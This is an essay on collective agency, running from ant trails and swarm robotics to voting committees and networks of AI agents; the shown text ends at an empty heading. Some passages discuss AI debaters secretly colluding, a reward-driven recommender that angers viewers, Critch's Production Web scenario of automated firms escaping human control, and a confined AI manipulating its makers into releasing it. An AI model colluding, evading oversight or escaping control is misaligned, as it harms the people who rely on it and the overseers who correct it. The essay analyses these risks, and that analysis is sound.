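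Kelly went too far when he wrote, "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears, there disappears human control," and one of his own stories is a counterexample. In Las Vegas, he watched nearly 5,000 people wave wands that were red on one side and green on the other. The graphics programmer Loren Carpenter had set up a camera and a computer that located every wand and counted the colours, and the counts moved the paddles in a game of Pong. The audience controlled the paddles together and played well with no captain. But Carpenter still controlled the system as a whole, because he had written the software, decided what each colour did, and could have ended the game by switching off the screen.

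### What queens and scouts do

Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz (2007) recount in *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* that some forty years of research found no supervisor in insect colonies. Naturalists had once believed that the queen gathered news from the whole colony and told the workers what to do. An ant has about twenty basic behaviours and no plan of the nest. Garnier and colleagues reject the "spirit of the hive", an idea of the Belgian writer Maurice Maeterlinck. Michael Crichton revived it in his novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of tiny robots has a collective mind that can plan ahead.

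A queen can affect the workers without commanding them. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) describe a termite queen whose scent weakens with distance. Workers build where the scent is within a certain range of strength, which produces a chamber that fits her body. A wax model of the queen has no such effect.

Individual ants can adjust to the size of their group without being told what it is. Gordon (1995), in *The expandable network of ant exploration*, let Argentine ant colonies of three sizes explore empty arenas of three sizes. The ants searched in more twisting paths when they were crowded than when they were sparse, which helps each group cover the space it has. An ant could do this just by responding to how often it bumps into others.

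Harvester ants use a similarly simple signal. Foragers wait near the nest entrance and go out more often when others come back quickly with seeds. In 2012 Gordon and the computer scientist Balaji Prabhakar pointed out that the internet's main protocol for sending data works in much the same way, speeding up when acknowledgements return promptly and slowing down when they don't. Their comparison is a model because it predicts how many foragers will leave at a given rate of return, and it does not require the colony or the internet to have a mind.

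Honeybees come closer to making a decision together. When a colony outgrows its hive, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts search for a new home. A scout that finds a good hollow advertises it by dancing, and dances longer for a better site. Other scouts inspect the site and may come back and dance for it too. The queen takes no part in the choice and goes where the swarm goes. The biologist Thomas Seeley, who describes the process in *Honeybee Democracy* (2010), found that the bees act on a quorum and do not wait until everyone agrees. When roughly twenty or thirty scouts are at one site at the same time, scouts return to the cluster and signal the rest to prepare for flight. In one experiment, Seeley offered each of five swarms four boxes that were too small and one of a good size, and four of the swarms chose the good one.

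A quorum lets a swarm choose quickly, but it also makes the choice vulnerable to cheating. Anyone who could place thirty false scouts in a bad box would decide for the whole swarm.

*Mighty societies, miniature citizens*, a *Los Angeles Times* review of a book by two biologists, quotes their view that the bees' method is "in effect, a democracy" and calls ants "more totalitarian". But no ant gives the others orders. The labels probably reflect how the insects look to people, since bees seem to be debating and ants marching.

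### A path that no ant chose

Insects also coordinate without signalling to one another directly. In 1959 the French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé explained how termites build without a leader. Each piece of work changes the structure, and the changed structure prompts the next piece. He called this stigmergy, which means coordination through marks left in a shared environment. A wasp adding a cell to its nest, for example, prefers a corner that already has three walls, so the comb grows in an orderly way although no wasp has a plan for it.

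Ants do something similar with scent, and around 1990 the Belgian biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues devised a simple test of it. They connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that had two equally long branches. At first the ants used both. Then, by chance, a few more took one branch. Because ants leave scent as they walk, that branch attracted more ants, which left more scent. Most of the ants ended up using one branch, and each branch was the busier one in about half of the trials.

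Deneubourg's formula gives the chance that the next ant takes branch A:

(*k* + *A*)ⁿ / [(*k* + *A*)ⁿ + (*k* + *B*)ⁿ]

*A* and *B* are the numbers of ants that have passed along each branch. The constant *k* sets how attractive an unmarked branch is, so when *k* is large, early ants have little effect on later choices. The exponent *n* measures how sharply the ants favour the stronger trail. For Argentine ants, Deneubourg and his colleagues used *k* = 20 and *n* = 2. If ten ants have taken A and none have taken B, the chance that the next ant takes A is 30² / (30² + 20²), or 69%.

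| Passages on A | Passages on B | Chance of A if *n* = 2 | Chance of A if *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52% | 51% |
| 10 | 0 | 69% | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 94% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99% | 89% |

If *n* is greater than 1, one branch's lead grows until every ant takes that branch. If *n* is less than 1, the traffic eventually evens out. If *n* is exactly 1, each branch's share of the traffic settles at a level that depends on chance.

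The colony has then settled on a path that no ant chose for it, and the path can be a bad one. Bonabeau and colleagues report that if a shorter branch opens only after the ants have marked a longer one, the colony does not switch. By the formula, after 1,000 passages on the old branch, only about one ant in 2,600 would try the new one. Black garden ants are individually cleverer, and their colonies avoid this mistake because an ant on the long branch often notices that it is heading the wrong way and turns back.

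Foraging honeybees also avoid the trap. Each forager follows a dance without comparing it with others, so the bees respond roughly in proportion to the signal, as in the last column of the table. Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues knew of no case in which foraging honeybees had abandoned one of several equally good sources (*The Trail Less Traveled*, 2012). A small difference in what each insect does therefore determines whether the whole colony settles on one choice.

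Researchers know the constants only loosely. Lanan and colleagues give *k* as 6 for black garden ants, which would raise the 69% after ten passages to 88%. Le Goff and Soulier (2014), in *Parameter estimation of a two-colored urn model class*, point out that Deneubourg and his colleagues got their values by matching a curve to a plot. Le Goff and Soulier report a new experiment with 50 trials of 100 Argentine ants, which entered a forked passage one at a time. One branch clearly won in fewer than ten trials, and they estimated *n* at about 1.1. A hundred ants may leave too little scent to produce a clear winner, so the result does not refute the model, but it is much weaker evidence for lock-in than the original bridge experiment.

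The formula also describes colonies better than it describes ants. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants*, filmed ants exploring an open arena and found that each ant turned in proportion to the difference between the scent on its left and right, divided by the total. That is the *n* = 1 response, which by itself should not produce lock-in. They attribute the colony's sharper choice to the way the ants wander. An ant that leans slightly towards the stronger scent, and wobbles only a little, will nearly always reach the fork on that side. In a simulation with this rule, about 70% of the ants ended up on one branch. Someone who saw only the colony's choice could easily think each ant's preference was much stronger than it is.

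### Swarms that engineers build

In 1987 the American programmer Craig Reynolds animated a flock of birds without drawing a path for each one. Every simulated bird followed three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to the middle of the group. The flock could split to pass an obstacle and join up again, although no rule described how the flock as a whole should move. Reynolds could still direct the flock by making every bird steer towards a particular place. Film-makers used the method for the bats in *Batman Returns* (1992).

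In the early 1990s Marco Dorigo, a doctoral student in Milan, used ant trails as a model for solving problems such as finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. In his program, simulated ants each build a complete tour, preferring nearby cities and links with a strong trail. The program then weakens every trail by a fixed fraction, and each ant strengthens the links it used, adding more if its tour was shorter. If an ant adds 1 divided by its tour's length, a 50-kilometre tour adds 0.02 to each of its links and a 100-kilometre tour adds only 0.01. If the trails lose half their strength every round, a link at 0.04 that no ant uses falls to 0.0025 after four rounds. The trails fade much faster than real ones, which helps the program abandon an early mistake that would have trapped Deneubourg's colony.

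Nobody directs the simulated ants, but a person decides that short tours are good, sets how fast the trails fade and stops the program. The same is true of some physical swarms. Harvard's engineering school describes ant-inspired robots that can build or dig together. Its researchers switched the swarm from putting up structures to taking them down by changing two settings: how strongly the robots follow a signal, and whether they drop material or remove it. The swarm needed no leader, and the researchers kept control because they could change these settings.

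When people coordinate through a shared environment, whoever runs it controls its settings. Heylighen argues in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that as a shared medium grows, each agent influences it less and is influenced by it more, until it makes more sense to think of the medium as directing the agents. On a restaurant review site, for example, diners choose places with many good reviews and then add more, like ants on the busier branch. The company that runs the site sorts the list, which gives it the same power that Bollen and Heylighen had over their word network.

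### Lanier's objection

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to the idea that online crowds were wise. His 2006 essay "Digital Maoism" described how Wikipedia called him a film director because of one short experimental film he had made years earlier, and how the error returned whenever anyone corrected it. He worried more about readers who treated the collective as a higher authority, and about websites that gathered and ranked other people's work until nobody could tell who had written it or why. Such a crowd can be foolish or cruel without anyone being held responsible.

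Lanier expected crowds to do well when somebody else sets the question, when a simple result such as a price shows how good the answer is, and when individuals check the quality of the information. Writing a fair biography fits these conditions badly, but Dorigo's program meets them almost perfectly, since a person poses the problem and the length of the tour measures the answer.

*Edge*, the website that published the essay, also published replies. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, denied that he or any prominent contributor thought the collective was all-wise. The internet writer Clay Shirky said that Lanier had attacked a caricature, because Wikipedia's editors argue and have rules and people who enforce them. Kelly conceded that a hive needs some direction from above but thought it needs surprisingly little. These replies are right about Wikipedia, where anyone can look up which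 account made a change. They also support Lanier's condition that identifiable people should check the work, so the two sides were closer on how to run an encyclopaedia than the essay's title suggests.

### Swarms of capable members

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish swarms of many simple units from groups of a few complex agents. Researchers now also build swarms from language models, in which every member is complex. An ant cannot describe the trail it follows, whereas a language model can read a plan, criticise it and write a better one.

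In *MusicSwarm* (Buehler, 2025), identical copies of a model composed music together, each working on its own bar and leaving cues about harmony and rhythm for the others. They produced long, coherent pieces without central control. Stigmergy, or coordination through such cues, can therefore work for language models, at least in music, where many different answers are acceptable.

*SwarmWorld* (2026), by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler, was a harder test. They placed hundreds of initially identical language-model agents in a simulated world, where each could see only its surroundings. The agents designed devices from the available materials and wrote the programs that ran them. The researchers then removed the agents and tested the devices against disturbances the agents had never faced, so a persuasive description of a device could not affect the results.

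According to *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary of the work by the technology institute Envisioning, the agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. They learned to reuse inventions mostly by looking at finished devices, as a termite responds to a half-built wall, and only sometimes by talking. Working as a swarm, they produced a broader and sturdier set of devices than the best of many agents working alone, though solitary agents were still competitive at making the single strongest device.

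Downes (2026), commenting on *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers' description of the mature society as "neither a globally synchronized collective nor a collection of independent agents". It consisted of local neighbourhoods with a few hubs, and some members connected one neighbourhood to another. Neither sense of "hive mind" fits this well, because there was no single will and some members mattered much more than others.

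Work in insect colonies can also be unevenly divided. The Outline reported a study in which about 30% of the workers in a fire ant colony did 70% of the work, which helped the colony dig tunnels faster. But an idle fire ant can take another's place fairly easily. A language-model agent that has become the main link between two parts of a network may hold notes and contacts that the others lack, so its loss could do more damage.

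*SwarmWorld* also weakens Heylighen's reply to the fear of the Borg. He expected identical members to be too uniform to cope with a varied world, but the paper's agents started out identical and took up different jobs.

Language models also draw on human culture. In *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment from the technology company Cognizant, agents had limited resources and lifespans, but the things they made could outlast them. The agents developed cooperative norms, divided up the work and tried to set up forms of government. This could have emerged from local interactions, as with ants on a bridge. But unlike ants, the models had learned from a great deal of human writing about laws and councils, so some of the agents may have been repeating what they had read.

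### Removing the centre or herding the swarm

The two senses of "hive mind" lead people to expect opposite things in a crisis. People who imagine a single mind look for a queen. They expect the danger to end if they destroy her, and they can hope to bargain with her because she could make and keep a promise. People who imagine a swarm expect to gain little by removing members, and they see nobody to threaten or persuade. They can change the conditions the members respond to, as a shepherd does, or accept that the outcome is uncertain. Kelly recommended some of this acceptance, advising readers to "Loosen all attachments to the sure and certain". But he also warned of emergent surprises in air traffic, which suggests that this attitude is better suited to beekeeping than to air traffic control.

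Both approaches have worked against botnets. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian company that hosted the command servers of several large botnets, and the world's spam fell by more than half almost at once. It recovered over the following months as the operators found new servers.

A later botnet, Gameover ZeuS, had no central server to cut off. Each infected computer kept a list of others and exchanged data with them. In 2014, investigators from several countries and private security researchers sent these computers false lists, which led them to connect to machines the investigators controlled. This was herding in Kelly's sense, because it steered the swarm through its normal behavior. The botnet still had an owner, though no machine in it acted as a queen. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running it, and the US government later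 offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest.

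## When many machines count as one agent

Prosecutors could name a suspect behind Gameover ZeuS, but when a group of machines has no obvious owner, neither sense of "hive mind" helps determine whether the group has a goal.

Heylighen's "collective stance" treats society as an organism where that is useful. He borrowed the name from Brian Gaines, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary. In *The Collective Stance in Modeling Expertise in Individuals and Organizations*, Gaines proposed viewing the human species as a single organism made of smaller ones that resemble it, including societies, organisations, individuals and the roles that one person plays. He wanted to explain how experts arise. Suppose two solicitors join a firm and one happens to win the first tax case. Clients with tax problems then go to her, she improves with practice, and her colleague, who gets little tax work,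 turns to divorce. The same feedback can lead others to send a certain kind of work to one department or one country.

This is a plausible account of specialisation at every scale, but it does not require a single organism. The firm ends up with a tax expert because separate clients each chose the solicitor with the better record.

The stance is also too broad to use as a test. If a group counted as an individual whenever treating it as one gave better predictions, a traffic jam would qualify. A helicopter reporter who tracks the jam as one object, creeping backwards at 15 kilometres an hour, can predict when it will reach the next junction much better than by following 400 separate cars. But the jam is not trying to reach the junction. If the police divert traffic before it gets there, the jam shrinks and disappears without looking for another way.

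The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is narrower. It means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. This works well for a chess program, whose next move people can often guess by asking which one would best protect its king. Assuming that the jam wants to reach the junction adds nothing to what we can already predict from its speed. But people can stretch this stance too. Heylighen and Beigi's *Mind outside Brain* uses it to treat the catalysts of elementary reactions as agents. That may suit their theory, in which mind and matter are aspects of one network of processes. But if a catalyst counts as an agent, learning that a computer network is one gives nobody a reason to worry.

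### A committee with its own opinions

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out stricter conditions. A group is an agent if it has beliefs, goals, and the ability to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. A water charity can meet all three. Its records list the villages without clean water, its charter commits it to supplying them, and its staff drill wells in the villages on the list. No member has to hold the beliefs personally, since a new director who has never heard of the villages can find them in the records.

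A group's beliefs also have to be consistent enough to act on, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a bank has a three-member loans committee and lends only to businesses that will make money and have honest owners.

| | P: the business will make money | Q: the owner is honest | P and Q: the bank should lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
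| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. If the committee adopts the majority view in every column, it will hold that the applicant is honest, that his business is sound, and that the bank lends to honest owners of sound businesses, yet it will refuse him the loan. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The committee can resolve this conflict in several ways. If it votes only on the reasons and lets the decision follow, it lends, although two of its three members think it should not. If it votes only on the loan, it refuses and must reject one of the reasons that most members accept. It can also always follow Ana, which keeps its answers consistent but lets one person decide everything. Unless its members change their minds, a consistent committee must depart from the majority on at least one question.

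The committee's decision can differ even more from its members' views. Suppose the bank adds a third condition, that the applicant has no other debts, and each member doubts a different condition. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so a committee that votes on the reasons makes the loan even though all three members think the bank should refuse it.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. If a procedure gives members equal weight and settles each issue by the same rule, using only the votes on that issue, then for some combinations of consistent individual opinions it will either contradict itself or leave an issue undecided. The group's opinions still depend entirely on its members, because the same votes always produce the same result. But asking the members what they think of the loan is not enough to work out what the committee will decide about it.

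A committee can make a loan that all its members oppose, solely because of its voting rule. The hive metaphor does not account for this in either of its senses. In a hive with one shared will, the members' opinions could not differ from the group's. A swarm with no will above that of the single bee would have no opinion of its own, so it could not disagree with its members either.

Some philosophers doubt that this makes the group an agent. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that a group's solving a problem requires only that several agents bring about the result, even if none of them could have done it alone. On this view, Ana, Ben and Chloe made the loan together by following a rule. That is a fair description of one loan, but over hundreds of loans, a regulator who wants to predict the next decision will do better by studying the bank's procedure and past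 commitments than by asking the members for their private opinions.

### From committees to AI systems

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that if the best explanations of a group's behaviour depend on attributing goals to it, there are good provisional grounds for thinking that the group really has them. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two rational players. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street fail this test, because attributing a common goal to them explains nothing. List also excludes workers on strike, who cooperate and may share an intention but remain separate agents. A group can be an agent even when its members disagree, as ministers in a government may.

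For Dennett, anything that people can reliably predict by assuming it has beliefs and desires is an agent, and there is nothing more to find out. But List treats successful prediction only as evidence that the thing has beliefs and goals and acts on them. An investigator who shares List's view would still want to look inside a network of programs that behaved like an agent, to see whether anything in it stored a goal.

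He suggests thinking of a group agent as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. But a company can do nothing unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system can keep running with little or no human involvement. A network of AI agents could depend on its members' decisions, like a company, and still run without people, like an AI system.

The loans committee shows how this could matter. Suppose a bank replaces Ana, Ben and Chloe with three AI models that give the same answers, and a program counts their votes on each condition. The system now makes loans that two of the three models would refuse. A tester who examined each model alone would find two cautious ones and might miss the problem. Fixing it requires changing how the program combines their votes. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue similarly in *Just aware enough* that tests of single drones reveal little about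 what a swarm can do. They also find little guidance on when to assess AI systems individually and when to assess them as a group.

### A causal test

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) express the idea of successful prediction mathematically. They compare two models of the same group. The detailed model includes every member, with its own options and goals, while the simple one replaces some or all of the members with a single agent that has one goal. A mapping translates between the two. The group counts as a collective agent if the simple model correctly predicts its joint behaviour, including after an intervention such as changing what an action leads to.

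Interventions matter because observation alone can mislead. Two church clocks that strike noon together look coordinated, but if somebody stops one, the other still strikes.

The test needs to exclude trivial cases. If an agent can have any goal, then a rock counts as a perfect agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Describing a rock this way never leads to a false prediction, or to a useful one. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if some change in its circumstances would change how it decides. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it would keep closing its switch in a cold room even if closing it now cooled the room.

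They also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. If no part would change how it decides in response to any other change, then the group is not a non-trivial agent either, provided that the simple model does not merge circumstances that the detailed model keeps separate. This could help with a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The method fails if the two secretly cooperate, so its users would want some assurance that the debaters do not form one agent.

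The first example is a common design for programs that learn from rewards. One part, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so neither aims for the reward itself.

A video service built this way might receive a reward whenever a viewer keeps watching. Suppose a mild clip angers 10% of viewers and a clip of a quarrel angers 80%. At first, 90% of angry viewers keep watching, but only 20% of calm ones do. Then tastes change, and 90% of calm viewers keep watching, but only 20% of angry ones do.

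| | Keep watching after the mild clip | Keep watching after the quarrel | The actor picks | A single reward-seeker would pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry viewers stay | 27% | 76% | Quarrel | Quarrel |
| Calm viewers stay | 83% | 34% | Mild clip | Mild clip |

When tastes change, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches clips, just as a single agent that wanted the reward would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for any such probabilities, as long as both parts do their jobs perfectly. The example also resolves a puzzle from an earlier method of analysis, which implied that neither the actor nor the critic had any incentive to change the state of the world, here the viewer's mood. The pair does have that incentive, and it makes people angry whenever that increases its reward. The goal clearly belongs to the pair and to neither part alone, although this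 would hardly surprise the engineers, who built the pair to earn rewards.

In the other, larger example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen's benefit was *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* varied from person to person. Citizens gained from their country's pollution up to a point and lost from the global total. The researchers then made citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether they could predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent with a goal of the same form.

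The researchers tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. The median rule adopts the middle vote. The random dictator rule adopts the choice of one citizen picked at random. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into national ones, then tested it on 500 more.

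| Voting rule | Error if one assumes pollution stays the same | Error if one treats countries as agents | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mathematics guaranteed that a country using that rule would behave like an agent with such a goal. The median result is better evidence, since nothing guaranteed it. The random dictator row suggests that a single ruler is not enough to make a group one agent. A country that obeys a different citizen each time always has a ruler, but it has no lasting goal that would help predict its next decision. The network may also have contributed to the failure, because random choices made the translation hard to learn.

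One important limit of the test is that its result depends on how the members reason. Suppose two friends get 1 point each if both go to the station café, 2 each if both go to the park café, and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the station, neither gains by going to the park alone, so both may go to the station. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the park, so the pair fails the test even though the friends want exactly the same thing. They pass if each chooses assuming that the other will respond sensibly to that choice. Copies of one AI model may find this easier than strangers do, and Jørgensen and colleagues expect the way agents reason to matter especially when they deal with copies of themselves.

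The framework also covers only groups that have settled into a stable pattern, not those that are still learning or that go round in cycles. An investigator has to guess what form the group's goal might take before running the test. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how to apply the test to language-model agents but have not yet done so. This would require changing what some of the agents know or gain and watching how the whole group responds, which is much easier in a laboratory than among programs that belong to rival companies.

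### Who answers for the group

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, think this kind of search starts from a mistake. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another in particular situations, partly by holding one another to account, rather than a property that individuals have to varying degrees. A parent who scolds a ten-year-old for breaking a window, but would not scold a baby for it, treats only the ten-year-old as an agent.

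Timaite and Castelle use a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, planning it, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having duties. Timaite and Castelle compare this scheme with six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and planning. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipating others or any form of accountability, in his case duties. As a test of whether people really see AI systems as agents, Timaite and Castelle ask whether anybody would give one a present and expect something in return.

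Their practical worry is "agency washing", in which a company avoids blame by saying its AI agent made the decision. They would prefer something like the licensing of self-driving cars in California, where officials have granted and withdrawn permission to operate. The authority that grants a licence can also decide in advance who will pay for an accident.

List has a similar worry but proposes a different remedy. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, as well as any people who carried out, authorised or designed what it did. He thinks AI systems may one day be responsible in the same way. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems to take high-stakes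 decisions only if their makers have built them to act as moral agents or somebody has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring machines to be moral agents is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality.

Timaite and Castelle are right that calling a group of machines an agent does not settle who should pay for the damage it causes, and that the label can be convenient for the owners. But whether people call the group an agent does not determine whether treating it as one helps predict its behaviour. A group of trading programs that pushes a price back up whenever one of them lowers it will do so whatever people call the group. An engineer trying to stop the programs needs to know about that behaviour, even though a court needs to know who set them running.

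### Four explanations for the same vans

Suppose 20 delivery firms in a town each use an AI agent to plan their routes, and their vans begin to fill a quiet street beside a school. There are at least four possible explanations. The agents may have chosen the street separately. They may all be carrying out the wishes of one principal, the person or organisation they act for. They may together form a collective agent with a goal of its own. Or competition between the firms may be sending vans there without any agent aiming for that result.

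All four look the same from the pavement, but the outcome differs between them if one firm orders its agent to keep out of the street.

| Explanation | Likely result of the order |
|---|---|
| Separate agents | That firm's vans leave, and the others carry on as before |
| One principal | The order works only if the principal lets it, but the principal could move all 20 fleets |
| Collective agent | The other agents rearrange their work to keep the joint plan going |
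| No agent | That firm's vans leave, its customers switch to faster firms, and those firms' vans take their place |

If the agents are separate, each may have independently chosen the street because roadworks make it quicker. Parents who think of a hive will suspect a plan and look for messages between the vans, but they won't find any. The council should then act on the individual agents, or on something they all rely on, such as a map that wrongly shows the street as a main road.

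If the vans have one principal, perhaps a routing company that all 20 firms have hired, the swarm metaphor is the misleading one, because it implies that nobody is in charge and that the town can only herd the vans or put up with them. The council would waste effort stopping vans one at a time when a call to the routing company, or a court order against it, could clear the street in an afternoon.

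A collective agent would be harder to deal with. Suppose the 20 planning programs exchange messages to share out deliveries. When the council puts up a barrier, some apply for permits while others send vans round through a car park. If no firm asked for this, and the best explanation is a joint goal of keeping the route open, then the group has a goal that its members' owners did not choose. As the loans committee shows, a group can pursue something that every member, asked alone, would reject. The brain metaphor may therefore be wrong to suggest a centre that the council could remove, and the metaphor of a hive with one will may be wrong to suggest that an inspector could find the goal in any member. People would have to change how the programs combine their decisions, for instance by cutting the messages between them or changing the rule for sharing deliveries, and then test the whole group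 again. The group might also fight to survive, as the organism metaphor leads people to expect, if staying in operation helped it to keep the route open, but that would have to be checked separately.

The explanation without an agent comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up.

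His more alarming example is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that gives managers good advice, then let it replace the managers, because firms that do not automate fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow. They supply cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

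Critch tells the story several times with different details. Software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers, but the ending stays the same. He attributes this to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop that keeps favouring whatever produces faster. The same kind of feedback corrects shortages in an ordinary market. He warns against treating such processes as agents because he thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit.

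The organism and hive metaphors encourage that confusion. People who say "the system" wants to get rid of them will look for a culprit to punish or a mind to bargain with. Critch also recommends reducing the pressure to compete and creating ways for competitors to cooperate. In another of his stories, two countries have each promised to answer any attack with total destruction, and a faulty detector starts a war. It makes little difference whether the final order comes from a machine or from a person who believes the machine. Better detectors would help, but so would an arrangement that did not rely on each side threatening to destroy the other.

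Some AI safety researchers objected that the Production Web depends on AI managers that already fail to serve their owners, because a manager that served its company's board well would warn the board before things went so far. Critch answered that boards might tell their AI managers to stop asking for approval, because a company that pauses to ask loses business to one that does not, even while every board wishes the others would slow down. Making each system serve its owner well would prevent most of the harm if the objectors are right, but if Critch is right, the owners would also need an agreement with one another, or a government that imposed one.

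The same disagreement could arise over the vans. If each firm sends vans past the school only because its rivals do, every firm may prefer a street with no vans, yet none can leave first without losing out to the others. The council could then close the street to all the firms' vans during school hours, and some firms might even support the closure. Critch noticed something similar about the walkers, that anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

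## Whether a distributed intelligence would be safer than a single one

In Critch's Production Web, people lose control to many competing companies, and no machine has to be far cleverer than the rest. Earlier writers often hoped that distributing intelligence widely would protect people. Those who pictured a global brain expected superhuman intelligence to be spread across people and machines, and thought this would make it friendly. Others pictured AI as a separate mind, and feared that one program would pull far ahead of everything else. Both groups predicted where such intelligence would appear and how well people could control it, and a writer could be right about one and wrong about the other.

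### The brain in a vat

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that once people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, somebody will build a more intelligent one. That machine would be better at designing machines, so it could build a still more intelligent successor, and so on until machines far surpass people.

The total improvement depends on how much each generation of machines gains. If every machine can design a successor 10% better than itself, ability more than doubles in eight generations and grows a hundredfold in 49. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. But he noted that small differences in ability between people can lead to big differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer,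 which an average person would not have done.

Chalmers also suggested that researchers might develop such systems inside a sealed simulated world and study them from outside. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen objected that nothing very intelligent could grow in there. His title refers to an old philosophical puzzle about a brain that scientists keep alive in a jar and feed with false experiences. The argument runs roughly like this:

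1. Intelligence develops through a constant, rich exchange with the world, by way of senses and actions.
2. A program sealed inside a computer has no such exchange.
3. A sealed program therefore cannot become superhumanly intelligent.
4. A network of people, computers and other technology does have that exchange.
5. Superhuman intelligence can therefore emerge only in distributed form, as a global brain.

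He concluded that the story of a confined AI manipulating its makers into releasing it was closer to "a paranoid fantasy" than to a realistic scenario.

The premise that intelligence needs contact with the world is plausible. Children learn what "heavy" means by lifting things, and a chemist who cannot run experiments cannot find out which of her ideas work. But the conclusion does not follow, because there are many possibilities between a sealed program and the whole of humanity. A single robot has a body, and a single program can have a web connection and use a laboratory. Chalmers made this point in *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, writing that if body and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can build them in or simulate them along with the brain. Heylighen had also argued that a program's growth would level off because it lacked values. Chalmers answered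 that Heylighen's only reason was that values need rich surroundings, which an AI could have.

Heylighen's argument is also less reassuring than it sounds. If he was right, a sealed program is harmless because it is not very capable, and a program becomes capable only when somebody connects it to the world. The harmless kind would therefore have little commercial value.

### Return to Eden

Heylighen set out what he expected instead in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), which appeared as a book chapter in 2014 under the main title "Return to Eden?". He expected the global brain to have practical versions of four attributes that believers ascribe to God within a few decades. It would know whatever people needed to solve their problems, be available everywhere, provide any product or service efficiently, and aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest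 number. An excited HuffPost summary (2014) told readers that the present would come to seem "hopelessly barbaric".

Safety depends on the fourth attribute, which has the least support. In 1996 Heylighen and Bollen thought it impossible to predict whether a network could merge what people want into one global good. A system that answers questions, delivers parcels and runs continuously could do all of that for whoever pays. Even a network that did pursue the greatest happiness of the greatest number might treat a minority badly.

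Heylighen worried about failures that cascade through a highly connected system, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of abilities that people no longer exercise, and a backlash against rapid change. None of these dangers involved the global brain wanting something that people did not. In his scenario, a "global immune system" would guard against the worst of them. In a later abstract he still called the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offered it as a counterweight to gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

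### One project far ahead

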